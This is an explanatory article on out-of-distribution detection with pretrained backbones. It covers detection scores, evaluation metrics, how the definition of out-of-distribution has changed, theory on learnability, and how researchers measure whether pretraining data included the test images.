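# Out-of-distribution exposure during pretraining and its effect on out-of-distribution detection

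## What out-of-distribution detection does and how pretrained models are used for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that fall outside the task a machine-learning model serves. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark for comparing detection methods, illustrates it with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will give even a photograph of an apple one of those ten labels, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and flags the apple, so that the system can withhold the label or pass the picture to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2021) gives the everyday example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. Mistakes are more serious in medicine. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu,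 Wang et al., 2024) points out that a medical model without a detector will misjudge diseases it has no label for.

Developers now rarely train such a classifier from scratch. Instead, they take a large network already trained on images or text scraped from the web and adapt it to the ten classes. The scraped data very probably included apples. Researchers who study pretraining exposure ask whether that makes the apple harder or easier to flag.

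### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to the classes or data that define the downstream task, which is the task developers adapt the model to. Any other input is OOD. By this definition, the apple is OOD for the CIFAR-10 classifier even if the pretraining data contained apples. Other definitions exist. For example, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) defines OOD separately for each stage of training.

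Inputs can differ from the ID data in two ways. A semantic shift changes the class, while a covariate shift changes the appearance but not the class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes and illustrates each with an example from driving. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class, and night-time is a covariate shift because only the light changes. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, where X stands for inputs and Y for labels, a covariate shift alters the distribution P(X) but keeps the set of labels, whereas a semantic shift alters P(Y) and therefore P(X) as well.

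Most detection research targets semantic shift. A good classifier should still label a blurry photograph of a dog correctly, because the blur doesn't change what the photograph shows. Yang and colleagues mention medical image classification as one exception, where a cautious developer may want the model to reject anything that deviates from its training data, including blurry images.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs are semantically close to the ID classes, and far-OOD inputs are not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues class other object photographs (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet-1K, because so many kinds of object are close to at least one of its 1,000 classes. For ImageNet-1K, the benchmark groups OOD datasets by how well existing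 detectors perform on them, so the "near" label depends partly on past results.

### Scores, thresholds and the two usual metrics

A detector computes a detection score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Here, a high score indicates ID, so the detector accepts inputs that score at or above the threshold and flags the rest. Developers usually set the threshold using only ID data because they do not know in advance what OOD inputs will arrive.

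To see how researchers grade a detector, suppose five ID inputs receive the scores in the left column below, and five OOD inputs receive 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

| ID score | OOD scores below it |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 5 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 2 |

The AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID input has the higher score, which here is 20 of 25, or 80%. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, describe the AUROC more simply as the probability that a random ID input has a higher score than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect detection gives 100%.

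AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single threshold. With a threshold of 0.70, the toy detector accepts four of the five ID inputs and one of the five OOD inputs, a false-positive rate of 20%. To accept the fifth ID input, the developer must lower the threshold to 0.40, which lets in three OOD inputs in total and raises the rate to 60%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, so the toy detector's FPR95 is 60%.

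The two metrics can change by very different amounts because FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs that look least typical. If the lowest ID score were 0.65 instead of 0.40, AUROC would rise from 80% to 88%, while FPR95 would drop from 60% to 20%.

Published FPR95 figures also depend on which class a paper treats as positive, so readers need to check this. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores changes FPR95, although Hendrycks and Gimpel note that it leaves AUROC unchanged. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as the positive class, so their figure is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. For the toy set with the raised score, FPR95 is 60% under their definition and 20% under the one above.

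### Four detection scores

Four scores recur throughout the literature on pretrained models. All are post-hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained network without retraining it. Outlier exposure, by contrast, deliberately includes sample outliers in a classifier's training. A classifier can be divided into a backbone and a final layer. The backbone turns an input x into a feature vector z, a list of numbers that summarises the input's content. The final layer turns z into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, and the classifier picks the class with the largest logit.

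**Maximum softmax probability.** The softmax function converts logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The intuition is that a classifier should be less confident about an object that fits none of its classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed using this confidence as a baseline score, found the raw probabilities misleading. Their classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%, because detection only requires digits to score higher than noise, and they usually did.

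**Energy.** Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with a quantity that keeps the overall size of the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

Here T is a temperature, which can be set to 1. An input with logits 10, 2 and 1 has the same softmax probabilities as one with logits 5, −3 and −4, because the gaps between the logits are identical, but their negative energies are about 10 and 5. Ordinary training lowers the energy of ID examples, so a high negative energy suggests an ID input. Liu and colleagues show that when T is 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. Both terms tend to be larger for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels part of the signal. In one real example, a CIFAR-10 image and a house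 number from the SVHN dataset had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the energy score reduced average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but average AUROC rose only from 90.90% to 91.88%. On a dataset of textures, the energy score improved FPR95 but lowered AUROC.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, skip the logits and measure how far the feature vector lies from the nearest ID class. From the fit set, the ID examples that supply a detector's statistics, they compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is

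$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix rescales the distance, so that the same deviation adds less to it in directions where ID examples vary a lot than in directions where they hardly vary. The method assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud, with the same shape for every class. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, the plain score gave an FPR95 of about 45%, against 68% for maximum softmax probability. Adding a small perturbation to the input and using a weighted sum of scores from several layers brought the FPR95 to under 4%. That last figure calls for some caution, because Zhang and colleagues list this work among those that tuned their settings on test samples.

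**Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour.** Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption, which their own features failed in a statistical test. They scale every feature vector to length one, store the vectors of the fit set, and rank them by distance from the test input. The score is the negative distance to the k-th closest:

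$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert} - z_{(k)} \right\rVert$$

An ID input should have many ID examples close by. Measuring the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour (k = 50 for CIFAR-10) prevents one stray example from determining the result. This method's FPR95 averaged 29.15% over five OOD datasets, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network, although Mahalanobis distance did much better on images of house numbers (9.24% against 27.97%).

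Maximum softmax probability and energy are computed from the logits, so they depend on the final layer's decision boundaries between the ID classes. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance use only features and don't depend on those boundaries, though Mahalanobis distance still needs class labels to compute its means. The table gives the AUROC that Zhang and colleagues measured for each method with networks trained on the ID classes.

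| Score | Uses | Fit set | CIFAR-10, near / far | ImageNet-1K, near / far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | none | 88.03 / 90.73 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | logits | none | 87.58 / 91.21 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | features | labelled | 84.20 / 89.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | features | unlabelled | 90.64 / 92.96 | 71.10 / 90.18 |

No detection score is best on every benchmark. Nearest-neighbour distance performs best on CIFAR-10, but on near-OOD inputs for ImageNet-1K it does worse than the simple softmax baseline, and Mahalanobis distance is not much better than chance.

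*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores cannot fully fix this. Logit-based scores measure whether the model is unsure which ID label to assign, and feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two, and an airplane may share those features. In one of the paper's tests, a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks was given dogs as OOD inputs. Cats and dogs overlapped in its features because training had not required it to tell them apart, and Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 53.7%.

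### Pretraining and adaptation

Pretraining changes what information a model's features contain. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, describe foundation models as large neural networks pretrained on massive, diverse datasets and then adapted to many tasks. A backbone trained on pictures of many objects may well separate dogs from cats even when the downstream task has no dog class. The training method matters as well as the data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and finds that in-distribution accuracy does not reliably predict detection performance.

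Three kinds of pretraining are common:

- **Supervised pretraining** uses human labels. The network learns to sort images into a fixed list of classes, often the 1,000 classes and 1.2 million images of ImageNet-1K. This pulls images of the same class together in feature space.
- **Self-supervised pretraining** takes its training signal from the data itself. A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Many image methods, among them MoCo v2 and DINO, train the network to give similar features to two altered copies of one photograph, for instance two different crops.
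- **Image-text contrastive pretraining** uses pictures with their captions. CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and one for text. Training draws the vectors of a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, so that images and phrases end up in a shared space.

Developers can then fit the backbone to a task in several ways. In full fine-tuning, they continue training all of its weights on ID examples, which can overwrite some of what it learned in pretraining. In linear probing, they freeze the backbone and train a single linear layer on its features. For a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 2,048 features, a probe for ten classes has 20,490 trainable parameters, compared with more than 20 million in the backbone. Linear probing leaves the features of an apple unchanged and learns only the boundaries between the ten ID classes.

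Zero-shot use needs no training images. The developer gives CLIP's text encoder the names of the classes, and the system assigns each picture to the name whose vector is closest. Zero-shot detection likewise uses only the names of the ID classes and scores a picture by how well it matches them, so it relies entirely on what pretraining covered. *ICONIC-444* (2026) tested three CLIP-based detectors on one task from its dataset of 3.1 million industrial images, and they generally did worse than specialised methods.

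A detector can also use a frozen backbone's features directly, without a classifier. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance require only features and a fit set, and fitting a single Gaussian to all ID examples removes the need for labels. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports that such label-free detectors improve as the backbone's representations improve, in both vision and language, and that the gap between local and global detectors disappears with scale. These results suggest that, at scale, the choice of backbone matters more than the choice of score.

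The word "pre-trained" has a different meaning in older papers. Liu and colleagues apply their energy score to a "CIFAR-10 pre-trained" network, and Lee and colleagues also speak of pre-trained classifiers. Both mean a network that has already finished training on the ID classes, with no earlier training on a broader corpus.

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small three-layer network on handwritten digits and a larger one on each of the two CIFAR datasets, then tested each network on images from elsewhere. Most later work also trained its classifiers from scratch, partly to keep comparisons with earlier methods fair. Because these classifiers had seen only the training data for their task, inputs unseen by the model and inputs outside the task were the same. Sun and colleagues, for example, defined OOD inputs as coming from a distribution "that the network has not been exposed to during training",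 which in their case meant images from outside CIFAR-10.

When pretraining data is scraped from the web, an input can fall outside the downstream task and still resemble images the model saw in pretraining. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* They took backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, fitted linear probes for CIFAR-10 and other small tasks, and used held-out ImageNet photographs as OOD inputs. These photographs lay outside every downstream task, but the backbones had learned from thousands of similar pictures. They expect this situation to become more common as pretraining sets grow, and they warn that a malicious user of a web application could deliberately submit web images that resemble the model's pretraining data.

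## Which distribution an input is outside of

The term "out-of-distribution" does not specify a distribution. This hardly matters for a classifier trained from scratch, because it has only one training set. For a system built on a pretrained backbone, the term could mean outside the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, or the set of classes that the user names.

The same picture can be inside one of these references and outside another. Suppose someone sends a pencil sketch of a truck to the CIFAR-10 classifier. Web-scraped pretraining data probably includes sketches of trucks, so the picture is inside the pretraining data. It is outside the fine-tuning data, because CIFAR-10 contains photographs, but inside the set of named classes, because "truck" is one of the ten. Zero-shot detection has no fine-tuning data, which leaves only the pretraining data and the class names. Lu and colleagues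 clarify in their survey that "ID" in this setting refers to the downstream task, not the pretraining data.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* extends the idea to every stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for instance if its probability falls below a chosen threshold. The paper's example is a coding instruction in an unusual format. Similar text may be common in a language model's pretraining data but absent from the instruction-response pairs used in its later training. If the model fails in this case, it has the knowledge it needs but does not follow the instruction, so teaching it more about programming would not fix the failure.

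### Exposure and task membership

The most important comparison for OOD detection is between the pretraining data and the task. For example, a factory might adapt a web-pretrained backbone to sort photographs of the parts it makes.

| | Inside pretraining | Outside pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the task (ID)** | A standard bolt that appears on thousands of web pages | A bracket that the factory designed after the pretraining scrape |
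| **Outside the task (OOD)** | A coffee mug that someone left on the conveyor | Another company's unreleased prototype |

The factory's detector should accept the top row and flag the bottom row. A detector that measured only how familiar an input was to the backbone would accept the left column and flag the right column, so it would wrongly accept the mug and wrongly flag the bracket.

Some experiments consist almost entirely of cases like these two. Miyai and colleagues (2023) treat low-resolution datasets as unexposed because, they argue, a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has no information about such images. CIFAR-10 is one of these datasets when CIFAR-100 defines the task. By the same reasoning, CIFAR-10 images are unexposed when CIFAR-10 defines the task, so the detector has to accept unexposed in-distribution images and flag exposed photographs from ImageNet.

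That classification is debatable. ImageNet contains many pictures of dogs, so the backbone has learned about dogs even if it was never trained on such small, blurry pictures of them. Miyai and colleagues count an input as exposed only if it resembles the pretraining data in both class and visual domain. Under a looser criterion that required only a similar class, a CIFAR-10 dog would move to the left column.

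### How the definition changed

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, states the older definition formally. Test data is OOD when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training:

$$D^{tr}(X,Y) \neq D^{te}(X,Y)$$

Read literally, this covers any difference between the training and test distributions, including a change in how common each class is. The 2021 survey by Yang and colleagues also starts from such a difference, but narrows it. They argue that for most tasks, "distribution" should mean the distribution of labels, so an input is OOD only if its label does not appear in the training data.

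The same survey also defines OOD inputs as those to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This definition covers both limits of the model and choices made by its developers. The survey gives game-playing agents and privacy-sensitive applications as cases where the choice is strict. Developers may want these systems to act only on inputs that match the training environment, so any change in P(X) makes an input OOD even if its label stays the same.

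With a pretrained backbone, an input can be outside the classifier's training distribution but inside the backbone's pretraining distribution. A backbone trained on web images can recognise apples, but CIFAR-10 has no apple class, so the developer of a CIFAR-10 classifier has no use for that ability.

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that neither older definition suits detection with CLIP. They define an OOD input as one that belongs to none of the ID classes the user has supplied as text. The detector should reject any input whose meaning falls outside this set of class labels, $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$. Whether an input is OOD therefore doesn't depend on CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. For example, adding "apple" to the labels changes an image of an apple from OOD to ID,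 even though the model's weights stay the same.

What CLIP learned about apples does not change what the detector should do with an input, but it may affect whether the detector does it.

The old definition is still in use. In a 2026 survey of foundation models, Yang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind the 2021 survey) describe OOD detection as identifying inputs that differ from the training distribution. They argue that even very large models are still limited by their training data.

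### Where the older meaning is still needed

A list of class names works well for defining a classifier's distribution, but not for deciding whether a question to a language model about yesterday's news is out of distribution. That depends on whether the model's training covered the event. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm* places recent facts and private documents among the inputs that no practical adjustment of a model's weights can handle, because the missing information is in neither the weights nor the question. It proposes looking the information up. To do that, a system must first detect that the information is missing, and a language model may give a fluent, confident and wrong answer instead.

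In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for vision-language models, which take images and text together. These models have no fixed list of categories, so testing them on a "new" category makes little sense. They therefore ask whether a model has learned enough in training about a particular object in a particular image. A familiar object can count as OOD if it has little to do with the main scene, or if it appears in an unusual or distorted form.

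Lin and colleagues looked for such cases by scoring pairs of images and object categories with several contrastive models. They labelled a pair "hard" if the models all classified it as OOD and "simple" if the classifications differed, then had people check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, 18,000 of them hard. Ten vision-language models did noticeably worse on it than on ID data, even though the categories were common.

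This procedure risks being circular. If some models select the inputs they find difficult, poor results from other models may show only that the inputs are difficult. Lin and colleagues partly answer this objection by reporting negligible overlap in meaning between their data and the training data of open-source models. They could not check closed models, whose training data is not public.

The main practical problem with the older meaning is hidden training data, because nobody can directly test whether an input lies outside the pretraining data without a representative sample of it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, and the model processes text one character at a time, so a misspelling cannot also change how the text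 splits into tokens. Misspelling a chosen share of the words, with one typo per word, produces inputs that were almost certainly not in the training data. The drawback is that the model is much smaller and more narrowly trained than the ones people use.

The class-list definition concerns whether an input should receive one of the task's labels, while the older definition concerns whether the model has learned enough to handle it. In the factory, the bracket should receive a label even though the backbone was never trained on brackets, and an engineer might want to know both facts.

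### Two opposing claims about exposure

*Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on representation learning, argues that pretraining sets are now so large that they very likely contain any given test sample. That is plausible for ordinary web photographs, but not for images of the factory's bracket. If the backbone was exposed to most outliers during pretraining, two opposing conclusions seem to follow.

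Claim A is that exposure hides outliers:

1. Detectors flag inputs that look unfamiliar.
2. Pretraining on outliers makes them look familiar.
3. Detectors therefore miss outliers that pretraining covered.

Claim B is that exposure makes outliers easier to detect, and so inflates benchmark results:

1. Detectors work well when the backbone's features separate outliers from ID inputs.
2. Pretraining on particular outliers teaches the backbone features that separate them.
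3. The outliers in benchmarks are mostly ones that pretraining covered.
4. Benchmark scores therefore overstate how well detectors handle truly novel inputs.

The doubtful step in Claim A is its first premise, because "unfamiliar" can mean unfamiliar to the backbone or unlike the ID data. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distance compare an input with the fit set, which includes pretraining images only if they are also ID examples. Maximum softmax probability and energy, when computed with a linear probe, come from a final layer trained only on ID examples. None of these scores directly measures how familiar an input is to the backbone. Supporting Claim A therefore requires evidence that exposure moves an outlier's detection score towards the scores of ID inputs.

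Claim B depends most on its second premise. A backbone pretrained without apples might still separate apples from cats and trucks, using what it learned from pears and tomatoes. If so, exposure to apples adds little, and the benchmark result is a fair estimate of performance on other unseen fruit. To test the premise, researchers would have to compare backbones that differ only in whether their pretraining data included the outliers, because a high score from a single pretrained model doesn't show whether exposure caused it.

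*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, also holds that pretraining changes the OOD problem in two opposite ways. It warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. This resembles Claim B, but it concerns a model's performance under a shift rather than detecting the shift.

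Research on outlier exposure gives some indirect support to the last step of Claim B. The loss for the classifier f has one term for ID examples (x, y) and another for outliers x′:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\ell(f(x),y) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\ell(f(x'),u)$$

where u assigns equal probability to every ID class and λ sets the weight of the outliers. Li and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the method is sensitive to the choice of outliers, because the features that separate ID from OOD data differ from one OOD dataset to the next. Learning to detect one kind of outlier may therefore do little for another. The comparison with pretraining is loose, however. Outlier exposure explicitly trains the classifier to be uncertain about the outliers, whereas a backbone learns from apples in the same way as from anything else in its pretraining data.

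Claims A and B can both be true if they concern different detectors. For example, a hypothetical backbone has two features, a and b, and a linear probe on it separates cats from trucks. The average cat is at (1, 0) and the average truck is at (−1, 0). The probe ignores b because b does not help separate the classes, and its logits are 2a for "cat" and −2a for "truck". In this example, the detectors' thresholds are just loose enough to accept the atypical cat in the table.

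| Input | a | b | Maximum softmax probability | Distance to nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cat | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Atypical cat | 0.8 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.02 |
| Apple, unexposed backbone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Apple, exposed backbone | 2 | 4 | above 0.99 | 4.12 |

Without exposure, the apple has weak features. The softmax detector flags it because the probe classifies it with low confidence, but the distance detector accepts it because it is closer to the average cat than the atypical cat is. Exposure gives the apple strong features. The distance detector now catches it easily, but the softmax detector accepts it because the probe classifies it as a cat with high confidence. Exposure has made the softmax detector worse and the distance detector better, as Claim A and the first half of Claim B predict.

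The result depends on where exposure moves the apple. At (0, 4) it would be far from both classes and on the boundary between them, so both detectors would flag it. Miyai and colleagues' experiments suggest that the pretraining method affects which outcome occurs.

### What overlap makes impossible

A separate line of theory deals with outliers that resemble ID inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm that sees only ID examples can guarantee good detection. They let α stand for the share of test inputs that are OOD and define the risk of a decision rule h as

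$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\, R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R^{\text{in}}$ is the rule's average loss on ID inputs and $R^{\text{out}}$ is its average loss on OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk as its training set grows. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration and for every value of α, which the algorithm is not given.

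Fang and colleagues show that this requires

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

A single rule must be able to come as close as possible to both the best result on ID inputs and the best result on OOD inputs.

When ID and OOD inputs overlap, it can be impossible to learn the best detection rule from ID examples alone. Suppose that a fifth of ID inputs and half of OOD inputs fall in a shared region where they are indistinguishable, that every mistake adds 1 to the loss, and that a fraction α of test inputs are OOD. A rule that accepts inputs in this region wrongly accepts half of OOD inputs, for an expected loss of 0.5α. A rule that rejects them wrongly rejects a fifth of ID inputs, for an expected loss of 0.2(1 − α). If 10% of test inputs are OOD, accepting is better (0.05 against 0.18). If 50% are OOD, rejecting is better (0.10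 against 0.25). The ID training data has the same distribution in both cases, so collecting more of it doesn't help choose between the rules.

The condition fails in this example. At α = 0.5, the left side is 0.10, but the right side is zero because accepting everything avoids all errors on ID inputs and rejecting everything avoids all errors on OOD inputs. Since the set of all possible distributions includes overlapping pairs like this one, Fang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can offer the guarantee for the whole set.

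A detector can fail to meet this guarantee and still perform well on average. In the example, a detector would have an AUROC of 95% if it gave its highest scores to inputs found only in the ID data, middling scores to the shared region and its lowest scores to everything else. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) also point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can be learnable despite overlap if the algorithm knows α in advance, although detection can't be perfect.

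Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can remain unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs never overlap, because any finite set of ID examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries between them. If a gap wider than some known distance τ separates the two, an algorithm can safely accept every input within τ of an ID example and reject the rest, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. Its risk approaches zero as the number of examples grows, but the number needed to reach a given risk may depend on the ID distribution unless the ID data occupies a region of limited size.

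These results concern overlap between ID and OOD data, whereas pretraining exposure is overlap between pretraining data and OOD data. The theorem doesn't involve the pretraining distribution. Coffee mugs are common on the web, but they look nothing like bolts or brackets, so the factory's ID and OOD inputs can be completely separate despite the exposure. If another company's prototype looks exactly like the factory's new bracket, the ID and OOD data overlap even though pretraining covered neither.

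Exposure can still matter indirectly, through the features. A detector with a frozen backbone takes feature vectors as input, not images, and the backbone may give nearly identical vectors to pictures people easily tell apart. The overlap result then applies to the features. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may provide the gap their positive result requires. Pretraining on mugs could create such a gap between mugs and bolts or leave them mixed together, depending on what the training method makes the backbone distinguish.

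## What counts as exposure and how it is measured

Pretraining can cover an outlier closely or only loosely, as a photograph from a common detection test can illustrate. Benchmarks that use ImageNet-1K as the ID data often take outliers from iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. *In or Out?* (2023), a critical review of these benchmarks, describes the usual subset as 10,000 photographs of 110 plant species outside the ID classes. Suppose one of these photographs is a close-up of a wildflower.

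### Degrees of exposure

| Degree | What the pretraining data contains |
|---|---|
| Exact item | The same photograph |
| Near-duplicate | A cropped or resized copy, or another shot of the same flower |
| Same class | Other pictures of the species |
| Same style or domain | Close-ups of other wild plants |
| Shared features only | Pictures with similar colours and textures, such as floral fabric |

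Class and style can vary independently, as semantic and covariate shift do. A botanical drawing of the wildflower species matches only the class, while a close-up of a daisy matches only the style. Almost any picture shares some features with the wildflower, so counting shared features as exposure would leave almost no unexposed inputs for comparison.

The degree of exposure also depends on the model. For backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1K, Miyai and colleagues describe iNaturalist images as visually similar to the pretraining data but without overlap in meaning, so the wildflower is exposed only by style. CLIP's web data may well include captioned photographs of the same species. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) infers from the scale of such datasets that CLIP has learned features of categories that appear in tests, but scale alone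 does not show that the data included this wildflower.

Research on language models uses a similar scale for contamination, which means test material in the training data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes three levels. Exact contamination is a copy of the test question. Semantic-level contamination is a paraphrase, roughly like a near-duplicate photograph. Domain-level contamination is other material from the same distribution, such as a different random part of the same benchmark. For the wildflower, that would be other iNaturalist photographs of the same species, which match both class and style.

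Chai and colleagues measured the effect of each level by fine-tuning language models on general instructions mixed with a few leaked benchmark questions and comparing them with models fine-tuned on the instructions alone. The table gives Mistral-7B's accuracy when each leaked question appeared three times in training. TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and MMLU tests knowledge of many academic and professional subjects.

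| Contamination | TruthfulQA, clean / contaminated | MMLU, clean / contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 28.7% / 97.6% | 45.1% / 89.2% |
| Semantic-level | 24.9% / 97.1% | 43.4% / 87.5% |
| Domain-level | 26.9% / 86.1% | 40.6% / 47.5% |

Paraphrases raised accuracy about as much as exact copies. Other questions from the same benchmark helped nearly as much on TruthfulQA but much less on MMLU, perhaps because a leaked law question is little help in answering one about chemistry. An audit that counts only copies can therefore miss other exposure that raises accuracy. The effects are probably a different size in pretraining, where the wildflower may appear once among hundreds of millions of pictures.

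Contamination also poses a different problem from exposure. A contaminated model scores too high because it has seen the answers. In OOD detection, the wildflower has no correct label within the task, so there is no answer to leak. Pretraining may supply the picture alone or with a caption, which Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, call image-only leakage and full leakage. A caption that names the species could teach CLIP to connect the flower with its name, but a caption such as "holiday 2016" could not.

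### Searching the training data

If the pretraining data is available, an auditor can search it for the wildflower. Comparing files is not enough, because resizing a photograph changes every byte. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) therefore runs separate checks for identical files, identical pixels and near-duplicates, and cautions that even all three together do not cover every form of exposure. The search for near-duplicates works by image retrieval:

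1. **Embed.** An image encoder turns the wildflower photograph and every pretraining image into feature vectors.
2. **Index.** Software organises the pretraining vectors so that it can search them without comparing the photograph with each one in turn.
3. **Find the nearest neighbours.** The search returns the pretraining images whose vectors are most similar to the photograph's. The usual measure is cosine similarity, $s(q,c) = \frac{q \cdot c}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert c\rVert}$, which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
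4. **Apply a threshold.** The auditor counts a neighbour as a candidate match if its similarity is high enough.
5. **Check by eye.** A person looks at the candidates and discards those that merely look alike.

Ramos and colleagues ran this kind of search on 20 parts of seven image datasets, using CLIP as the encoder. They call a match hard leakage (an identical image) if the similarity is at least 0.98, and soft leakage (a nearly identical image) if it is between 0.95 and 0.98. The largest collection they searched was LAION, an open set of about 407 million captioned web images. The table gives the share of test images with a hard or soft match in LAION.

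| Test images from | Matched in LAION |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

The first two rows are not independent, because TextCaps is a subset of OpenImages. Most of the matches were near-duplicates. Hard leakage was generally below 3%, while soft leakage into LAION reached 7.91%.

These rates are probably too low. To choose the thresholds, Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 Flickr30k photographs with crops, rotations, colour changes and similar edits, and searched for the originals. The search matched every unaltered photograph at both thresholds, but only 8% of the altered copies at the stricter threshold and 16% at the looser one. Some of the alterations, such as inverted colours, are rare on the web, so the miss rate for ordinary copies may be lower.

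False matches could push the rates the other way. They were extremely rare in the Flickr30k test, but LAION is about 13,000 times larger, so each photograph has far more chances of a coincidental match. Checking matches by hand can change the result substantially. In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026), a copy-detection model proposed 1,195 candidate pairs, but human inspection confirmed that only 15 of 25,417 images overlapped. That audit used a different encoder and threshold, so its 0.06% overlap rate is not directly comparable with the rates above.

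The measured exposure rate depends on how a match is defined. *ReuScope* (2026), an audit of medical images, first paired each validation image with one training image and found that 4.66% passed its similarity threshold. With the same data and threshold, the rate rose to 6.90% when a match with any training image counted.

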